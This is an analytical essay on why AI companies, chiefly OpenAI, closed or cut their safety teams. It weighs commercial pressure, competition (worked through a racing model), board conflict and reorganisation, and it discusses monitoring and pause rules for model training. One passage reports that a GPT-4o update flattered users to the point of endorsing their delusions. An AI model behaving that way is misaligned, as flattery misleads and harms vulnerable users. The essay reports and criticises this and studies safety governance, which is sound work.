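NASA's experience suggests that keeping a separate safety organisation is not enough to prevent accidents. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

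The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but had mostly gone along with what they heard. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not do their own detailed analysis. Engineers worried about the wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe.

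The board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA eventually placed people with this authority close to its projects but paid them from outside the projects' budgets. This lends some support to Chen's side of the argument, since it means a safety engineer can work close to a project and still be independent.

The comparison has limits. Foam shedding violated NASA's written requirements for the shuttle, but frontier models have far fewer requirements that can be checked so definitely. An accident inquiry also examines one failure, so it doesn't show how many problems safety staff who lacked independence caught on other flights.

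#### The 737 MAX

Boeing is a closer comparison for building safety work into research teams. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA doesn't have enough experts. This reasoning is nearly the same as the AI companies' first premise. In an older version of the system, these employees dealt directly with the FAA. Since 2009, Boeing's managers have chosen and supervised the ones at Boeing.

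Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that one of the employees with delegated powers had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing nevertheless kept the design. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

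Airlines became much safer during the decades in which regulators relied on delegation, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation usually fails. It is better evidence that expertise and an early warning are not enough. Boeing's staff also had a duty to an outside regulator, which should have made it easier for them to object than it is for safety researchers at AI companies, who do not certify models on a regulator's behalf.

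### One release under two structures

Alder, the hypothetical lab with a twelve-person biosecurity team, is an example of where a warning might get lost. Suppose its next model is due out in eight weeks. In an early test, the model helps a beginner through a difficult laboratory step more often than anyone expected. This could be luck, or the first sign that the model has crossed one of Alder's thresholds.

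| Stage | How a separate team could lose the warning | How an integrated team could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | The team does not have the model yet, so no tester sees the result | A tester sees it, but the trainers improve the score on that one test and move on |
| Full testing | The model arrives two weeks before launch, and the team has time only for its standard tests | The group head, whose own model it is, decides that more tests are not worth a delay |
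| Writing up | Researchers say the testers have misunderstood the model, and executives believe them | The tester softens the finding to stay on good terms with close colleagues |
| Decision | Executives read the warning and overrule it | Executives hear that the model is ready and never learn there was a warning |
| After release | Nobody tells the team about new ways of using the model | The group is busy with its next model, and nobody outside it knows what to look for |

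A separate safety team is most likely to fail early, because it lacks information. A safety team built into a research team does better at that stage but worse later, when someone has to argue that an uncertain finding should delay a colleague's launch. If the evidence is overwhelming, either structure will probably work. The choice between them matters most when a reasonable person could dismiss the result.

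An integrated team's failures are also harder to trace. If a separate team puts a warning in writing, a board member or investigator can find it later, but a doubt that two colleagues settle in conversation leaves no record. OpenAI's governance framework helps a little, because the company has to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what might invalidate that judgement. But the document can include only the doubts that reach the person writing it.

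### Three lines of defence

Other industries have tried to get the benefits of both structures by dividing the work. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied a model from corporate risk management to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product developers, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and similar subjects, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

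In these terms, the companies are right that the first line needs safety skills. But when they supply those skills by moving second-line staff into the first line, fewer people have the job of disagreeing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still does some second-line work. The board committee is not a third line in Schuett's sense, because it is part of the board that auditors would report to.

Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the three lines model works, and banking gives some reason for doubt. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in many banks. Staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

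### When integration could work

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are the best example so far of integration with some protection built in. When automated monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, they page the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened to the Columbia engineers. However, OpenAI expects the pause rather than requiring it, and a pause of a few hours is much less disruptive than a missed launch.

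The same burden of proof should apply to releases, where it would matter more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Even a rough version would force someone to write down why a model is safe enough, and someone outside the project could then challenge the argument.

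Embedded safety staff also need a second reporting line. The head of a research group can assign their daily tasks, but someone who isn't responsible for launches should decide their pay and promotion, and they should be able to send findings to that person without asking permission. At OpenAI, this could be an executive outside research or the board committee, but not Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety.

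Safety researchers need compute that the research group can't take back when it gets busy. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. This figure is unrelated to the 20% the company promised in 2023, but the new arrangement is in one way better designed, because monitoring grows automatically as the company runs more models. However, it covers only monitoring. A researcher who wants to spend three months on a problem that no current model has would still need a separate compute budget, and Superalignment struggled to get chips for that kind of work.

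Finally, one named person should have the authority to hold a release, and should have to sign before it goes ahead. That person needs to see the evidence on every kind of risk, including dangers that neither the biology lead nor the cybersecurity lead covers. If executives can overrule the decision, they should have to do it in writing and tell the board. A company that prefers to build safety work into its research teams could adopt all of these measures without creating a separate safety department.

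## The commercial-pressure explanation

Critics who blame commercial pressure for the loss of safety teams mean different things by it. In the deliberate-choice version, a company's leaders knowingly give up safety for profit. In the competition version, even careful leaders cut safety work because a less careful rival would otherwise overtake them. In the drift version, deadlines, targets and customers gradually shift attention to products without anyone deciding against safety.

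The versions of the commercial-pressure explanation call for different remedies. A board could replace leaders who made a bad choice, but if competition drove the decision, their successors would face the same rivals. Drift could continue even under leaders who sincerely care about safety, because they would have to notice it before they could correct it.

### Who holds which version

A few days after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, a law professor made the clearest case for deliberate choice, arguing by elimination in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). Salib reasoned that researchers who truly feared advanced AI would not leave the best place to work on the problem unless OpenAI had given up on it. Sutskever and Leike weren't defending an obsolete project to save their careers, since they could easily have found prestigious work making models more capable. Ten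 months was also too short a time for OpenAI's leaders to be sure that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Salib concluded that the most likely remaining explanation was that the company had "simply abandoned public safety in favor of profit".

The argument has a gap. Leike went to Anthropic, so he may have left because he could do the same work better there, even if OpenAI still cared about safety but funded it badly. Salib also wrote that OpenAI and its competitors were racing as fast as they could, and a company in a race may cut safety work that its leaders still value.

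Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company's latest mission statement leaves out the word "safely". Ebrahim thought that this and the company's restructuring showed OpenAI "making its profits a higher priority" than safety. OpenAI said that its wording and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". The edit that removed "safely" also removed a phrase saying that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which bears more directly on commercial pressure, though a mission statement is weak evidence of how a company spends its money.

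Miles Brundage comes closest to the competition version. In a passage quoted by Meyer, he writes that AI companies in general struggle to make credible promises about safety, or to verify one another's, and that this encourages "corner-cutting". If no company can check that its rivals are being careful, each has a reason to assume that they aren't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point as an expert witness for Musk, describing winner-take-all pressure around AGI and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*.

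Most of OpenAI's former employees describe something closer to a gradual shift in priorities. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products over the years, and he did not mention investors or rivals. Rosie Campbell described a research organisation that gradually became a product company. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished.

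Daniel Kokotajlo's account is the hardest to classify. Salib quotes him as having "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He blames the leaders, but he questions their ability as much as their motives. His remark that colleagues were individually giving up sounds more like drift.

### The premises

Whichever version is right, the explanation needs roughly these steps:

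1. Safety work uses compute, staff and time that products also need.
2. The pressure to sell products and raise money has grown.
3. Leaders respond by cutting the resources or authority of safety teams.
4. Some of those cuts go as far as disbanding a team.

The evidence is good for the first two steps, mixed for the third, and thin for the fourth.

### What safety work costs

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI refused requests for compute from its Superalignment team. This is the clearest example of safety work competing with the rest of a company. Meyer writes that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, frequently had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team.

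Testing is probably limited more by time than by money. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars preparing human evaluators for GPT-4o, which is very little for a company of its size. A delay could cost much more. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $250 million a week, so if a new model raised revenue by a hypothetical 5%, each week of waiting would cost about $12.5 million. Executives might therefore pay for tests willingly but still object to the weeks they take.

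The best objection to this premise is that safe products also sell. Businesses want a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, had an estimated 40% of the business market in March 2026, against OpenAI's 27%, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August.

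Anthropic's sales may come more from how well its models write software than from its reputation for caution. More importantly, customers mostly pay to avoid harms they would suffer themselves. A bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that can't help a stranger make a pathogen, and nobody buys research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. So the objection holds for product safeguards, but much less well for long-term alignment or tests for catastrophic risks.

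This distinction fits OpenAI's closures better than those at Microsoft and Meta, whose teams worked on product harms. But some of those harms affected people who weren't customers, such as artists whose work Bing Image Creator could nearly copy.

### The growing need for money

OpenAI needs money to cover its spending. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Quartz (2026) puts its net loss at $38.5 billion. That is over $17 billion more than the gap between spending and revenue, so much of the loss must have come from something other than running costs.

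OpenAI's fundraising terms also pushed it towards profit. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Gioino, the money would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not restructured into a more conventional company with uncapped profits for investors. OpenAI did restructure, leaving its nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake. By the time of the Musk trial in May 2026, the company's valuation had reached $852 billion, and anyone who invests at that price needs it to become a far larger business.

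OpenAI then prepared to sell shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026). *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) quotes a company statement that the listing might take a while because some of what OpenAI wanted to do, which it didn't specify, was "likely easier as a private company". In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina, who also reported that OpenAI's losses were widening.

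In March 2026, between the start of advertising and the filing, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff to drop "side quests." Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, quoted her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Altman shared the strategy she was presenting. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) describes the message as a call to focus on the core business.

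Simo seems to have been talking about OpenAI having too many products, and there is no report that she counted safety among the distractions. Still, staff who are told they "really have to nail productivity" for business customers may find it harder to defend a project that has no customers. The Financial Times later connected the Preparedness changes to streamlining before the listing. This makes a link to commercial pressure more plausible, but it doesn't show who made which decisions.

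OpenAI's defence is that commercial money pays for safety too. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He has a point, since a lab without chips cannot study frontier models, and OpenAI could hardly employ 200 safety staff on donations the size of its early ones. But the money helps safety work only if executives spend it there, and Superalignment was short of compute even as OpenAI kept buying more.

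Timing is a better objection. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, months before the $6.6 billion round and about two years before it filed for a listing, so the listing can't explain the closure. A defender of the premise would have to point to commercial pressure that already existed, such as the launch of GPT-4o that same month.

#### Hitzig and the advertisements

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay, she accepted that models are expensive to run and did not object to advertising as such.

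People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and Hitzig saw a serious risk of manipulation if OpenAI used that record to advertise to them. She did not trust the company to keep its promises (The Decoder, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). She also thought OpenAI risked repeating the mistakes Facebook had made a decade earlier (Creative Collaboration, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of “Facebook” path*, 2026).

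This argument is a fairly pure example of the drift version because it doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having bad intentions now. Once a company earns money from advertisers, each later decision about privacy affects its revenue. Hitzig's resignation is good evidence that someone who worked on both safety and pricing thought the two were in conflict, but it has little to do with the disbanding of teams.

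### How pressure becomes a cut

The competition version has a mathematical counterpart that is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They used these definitions:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
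- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. Each team chooses its own.
- **The winning rule** is that the team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- **The outcome** depends only on the winner. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
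- **Enmity (e)** measures how much a team minds losing. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a lab called Alder has a capability of 1.0 and its only rival, Birch, has 0.7. Both labs know that Alder leads by 0.3, and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.2. Birch can beat that with any safety level below 0.5. At 0.49, Birch would win the race and have a 49% chance of success. It would get nothing if Alder won, because Alder's success is worth 0 to it. So Birch cuts its precautions. Alder must now go below 0.79 to win, which gives Birch a reason to cut again.

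The cuts stop when Alder's safety level reaches 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.7. Birch could match that score only by taking no precautions at all, and it would gain nothing by doing so because disaster would then be certain. Alder wins the race with a 70% chance of disaster.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If Δ is Alder's lead and Alder wins at safety level s, Birch can expect s × (1 − e). If Birch just overtakes Alder, it can expect about s − Δ. Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Alder can't go above that level without giving Birch a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, with the leading team's safety level equal to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Alder's level is therefore 0.3/1 = 0.3.

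| Alder's lead | Enmity | Alder's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Both labs in this example count disaster as the worst possible result, yet Alder cuts most of its precautions while it is ahead. If the model is even roughly right, outsiders can't infer from a cut that a company's leaders have stopped caring about safety, which is the inference Salib makes.

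Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With full enmity, a maximum capability of 1 and teams that know one another's capability, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More surprisingly, knowing about capability also raises the risk. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk would be 50%.

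People in the industry do express views similar to full enmity, extreme as it sounds. Joshua Achiam testified at the Musk trial about a staff meeting in 2018, when Musk was leaving OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam had understood that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared that anyone else who got it would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Anthropic used a milder form of the same reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

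The model leaves out a great deal, and some of the omissions matter for this dispute:

- Safety only ever slows a team down. A safer model can't attract customers, and precautions can't help researchers to build a better one.
- There is one race with one winner. Real labs release many models, earn money along the way and can recover from a late launch.
- No government sets rules, no court awards damages and the teams make no agreements. (Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a remedy.)
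- Every team has the same enmity and knows exactly how much risk it is taking.
- Each team is a single decision-maker. It has no safety staff who might argue with the boss, and no unit that the boss could close.

The 70% therefore doesn't estimate anything real. The model shows how competition could lead careful people to accept a danger none of them wants, and it suggests that the pressure grows as a lead shrinks. It can't explain why a company would close a team rather than shorten its tests.

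Incentives inside a company can have a similar effect without any race. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who divide their effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. If pay depends heavily on the measurable task, employees will neglect the other, even when their employer needs both. Launch dates and user numbers are easy to measure, but it is hard to count disasters that were prevented. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how this can affect a decision, though nobody has suggested that bonuses were involved. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it had responded well. The model then flattered people to the point of endorsing their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it after four days.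 Holmström and Milgrom suggested, among other things, assigning the two kinds of task to separate jobs, which is a decent argument for a separate safety team.

### Shorter tests

The best evidence that OpenAI's leaders cut safety work to meet commercial deadlines comes from the testing of GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and was the first major model to go through the new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

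A member of the Preparedness team gave the paper a different account. He agreed that the tests were done in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he said a week had been enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand, lined up evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

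The fallback is to the team's credit, and it makes the charge of recklessness harder to sustain. It also shows how little room there was to move the date. A bad result was supposed to change which version OpenAI launched, while the launch itself went ahead. The company's spokesperson said that it "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. (Meyer gives the testing period as nine days, which hardly changes the picture.)

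Less than a year later, eight people at OpenAI and outside testing groups told the Financial Times that they now had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, also described a reduction from months to days.

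The testers blamed competition, especially from companies such as China's DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reproduces quotations from one person testing o3, who called the approach "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". The same person said OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand for it was greater. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

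OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of the tests. It also said it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a plausible reason for shorter testing, but it works best for repeating tests that somebody has already thought of. A team that has tested several models already has its questions and software, so it can repeat in days what once took weeks. GPT-4 was also less familiar to testers than later models were. Most worryingly, the testers said they had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with only a week would miss capabilities that take two months to find, however good their software is. The report also described tests on earlier, less capable versions of models than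 the ones OpenAI released, a problem that faster testing would not fix.

The race model predicts these shorter times, because OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals when it tested GPT-4 and had much less of a lead by April 2025. The shorter times are also hard to reconcile with the company's 2024 promise to allow more time, unless it meant more time relative to the work left after automation. The main evidence against the commercial-pressure explanation came later, when OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 and shelved another launch that October. These decisions show that its leaders do sometimes change a date because of a test result.

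### What the Musk trial added

Rosie Campbell testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. She said that when she joined OpenAI in 2021, people there often talked about AGI and safety. About half of her team left OpenAI when it closed AGI Readiness, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Sarkari Forms' repost of a Business Insider article. She was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced.

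Campbell conceded several points that weaken Musk's use of her testimony:

- OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to pursue AGI, as AIChief's *Musk's Lawsuit Puts OpenAI's Safety to the Test* reported. She maintained that building a superintelligent model without proper safety measures would still not fit the mission.
- Commercial AI products require large amounts of computing power, although in her view it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra.
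- xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This was only what AIChief calls a "speculative opinion".
- She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in 2023. She explained that she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Her remarks about money and compute are hard to reconcile. She may have meant that OpenAI could have pursued its mission by studying and advising on AGI without building it first, but it would then have been a very different organisation. Her reason for signing the letter is more relevant to the competition version of the explanation. She was worried about safety and had doubts about the leader, but she backed the leader because the alternative looked worse.

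Campbell also described how Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review group, had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have procedures that people reliably followed before the stakes rose.

Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Tasha McCauley, a director who had voted to fire Altman, gave a similar account of GPT-4 Turbo. News reports of the trial seem to have treated the India release and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as one incident, though they were probably separate. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

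If Murati is right, the chief executive avoided a review by misdescribing legal advice, which is better evidence about safety staff's authority than anything about budgets. But his motive is unclear. He may have wanted to launch sooner, or thought the review pointless for a small update. The incident also happened before OpenAI closed any of the teams in question.

OpenAI board member Zico Kolter disagreed, saying, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." Kolter is an AI safety researcher and sees more of the company's safety decisions than any outsider, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he joined the board in August 2024, after the GPT-4o tests and the end of Superalignment, and he was defending decisions that his own committee oversees.

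Musk's lawyers did find evidence of financial motives. Greg Brockman had written in a private journal that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and was testifying for OpenAI, said his stake was worth more than $50 million. Safety staff with stakes that large also have a reason to want a successful listing. But the deliberate-choice version needs evidence of a decision, such as a message in which an executive knowingly accepted a more dangerous model for the sake of profit, and no such message seems to have emerged.

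On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety. According to ABC News, the judge had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

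### From cuts to closures

A company under commercial pressure can spend years shortening a safety team's tests and refusing its requests for chips without disbanding the team. OpenAI's Preparedness team had a hard time with GPT-4o in 2024, when it had its own head and, by its representative's account, the full support of top executives. OpenAI still had a preparedness team two years later.

Closing a safety team brings bad publicity, and it saves little money when the company moves the staff to other jobs, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Leaders who only want cheaper or faster safety work can keep the team but give it fewer chips and less time.

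Closing a safety team removes a group that can remind executives of a promise or object to a launch date, and executives may value this more than the savings on salaries. This is the most plausible link between the third premise and the fourth. The evidence for it is much better at Microsoft, where John Montgomery told the ethics team that pressure to ship was behind its break-up, than at OpenAI, where nobody has produced a comparable recording or memo. OpenAI's teams also lost their leaders, changed their research plans and went through the ordinary reorganisations of a fast-growing company, any of which can end a team without commercial pressure.

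## Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Commercial pressure is one of at least eight plausible reasons for a safety team to close. The team may have been on the losing side of a fight over the chief executive, or its founder may have left. The company's leaders may no longer believe in its research, or may suspect its members of leaking. Competitors may hire its staff, some members may leave to speak more freely, or the closure may be part of an ordinary reorganization. Several of these reasons better explain why people leave than why a company closes a team.

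### The board conflict of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Ilya Sutskever, fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and the board agreed to rehire him on 21 November. Sutskever and two other directors who had worried about AGI safety lost their seats.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, disagreed that safety had lost to profit. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board repeated this finding in The Economist in May 2024, when former directors said otherwise (Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)).

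Distrust and safety are hard to separate here, though. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

The aftermath mattered more for the safety teams than the board's reasons did. In testimony in 2026, Altman called the events an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever no longer directed Superalignment. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that the loss of the three directors "sort of sealed the deal" for him. By May 2024 OpenAI had lost at least seven people working on AGI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*,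 and an insider described trust in Altman as "collapsing bit by bit".

But Kokotajlo's doubts began before the conflict, and he had already thought about leaving. What happened to people afterward also didn't depend neatly on which side they had taken. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati faced "lingering resentment" over her part in Altman's removal, yet she stayed on as chief technology officer until September 2024 and was among the executives who turned down Superalignment's requests for compute. Aleksander Mądry lost his job as head of Preparedness in July 2024, although Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* put him on Altman's side.

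### Founders, research taste and the door

In April 2026, a member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as "roon" offered the simplest alternative explanation, that when teams dissolve it "usually has more to do with people than functions" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). Research teams often form around one person's idea, and their members may have joined mainly to work with that person. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed as their leaders left.

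However, leaders also leave because they see a closure coming, and OpenAI says it began integrating Superalignment before either leader announced his departure. A company that wants to keep a function can usually find someone else to run it. When Lilian Weng left her job running safety systems in 2024, OpenAI gave it to Johannes Heidecke.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's leaders honestly thought the research was misguided. "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," Altman told The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi. Some prominent researchers went further in 2024. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun were among those who thought AGI was decades away and worries about it were overhyped, according to Goldman.

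Altman is hard to place in that camp. He sounded more cautious about timing in early 2024, and The Decoder suggested that a change of view about near-term AGI might explain the neglect of safety research. But by June 2025 he was writing that "the takeoff has started". If he disagreed with the safety researchers by then, it was probably about method. OpenAI also didn't give this explanation itself. It said Superalignment's work would continue, which counts against the idea that it had decided the research was wrong.

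Competitors hired some of the people who left. Jan Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Weng went to Thinking Machines, Murati's new company. OpenAI seems to have worried about such losses early, since Leike told The New Yorker that creating Superalignment had been "a pretty effective retention tool". But safety staff move in both directions. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers in 2025, by TNW's count. Competitors' hiring also does little to explain why nobody replaced the people who left.

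Some researchers left more to speak freely than to take another job. Miles Brundage gave this as one of his reasons. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which by his account put at risk shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about AGI. If he is right, the wish to speak from outside was partly a reaction to the company's commercial interests, so it is not really a separate cause. In any case, it explains individual resignations, mostly by people who work on policy, but not the disbanding of their teams, which a company could have kept going.

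### Suspicion of leaks

In April 2024, a month before it closed its Superalignment team, OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on it, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarises a report in The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov had moved to research on reasoning, so the firings were not limited to people in safety jobs.

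Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, according to NDTV, and he denies that it contained anything sensitive. He also says that OpenAI had already formally warned him for raising security concerns with the board, and that it questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). This is his own account of his dismissal, but if OpenAI did question him about loyalty, the firing had as much to do with the board conflict as with the document.

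The October 2026 dismissals followed a similar pattern. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research firm OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email through access it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a number of clear violations, and it did not connect the firings to METR or the break-in.

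Safety researchers have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, because outsiders review their work and test their models. A secrecy rule can therefore affect them most even if the company enforces it evenly. Suspicion of leaks is a plausible reason why safety teams lose people and why those who stay become cautious. It does not explain closures well, since Superalignment still had about 25 members after the April firings, and no team closed in October 2026.

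### Ordinary reorganisation

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, and a company that doubles in size will reorganise. Other parts of the company changed too. TNW reported that OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video app Sora and the technology chief of its enterprise business on the same day in April 2026. It has since shut Sora down. Axios reported in August that Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership to overtake Anthropic among business customers.

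What nobody outside OpenAI knows is how often a typical team there ends. Suppose every team has the same chance of ending in any given year, and the company starts four safety teams. At 50% a year, a team has a 12.5% chance of surviving three years, so it has an 87.5% chance of ending, and the chance that all four end is 0.875⁴, or about 59%. At 30% a year the same sum gives 19%, and at 10% it gives about half of 1%. Four closures could be unremarkable or very suspicious, depending on a number that nobody has published. (Counting only closed teams also leaves out alignment and safety systems, which still exist.)

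### What each cause should look like

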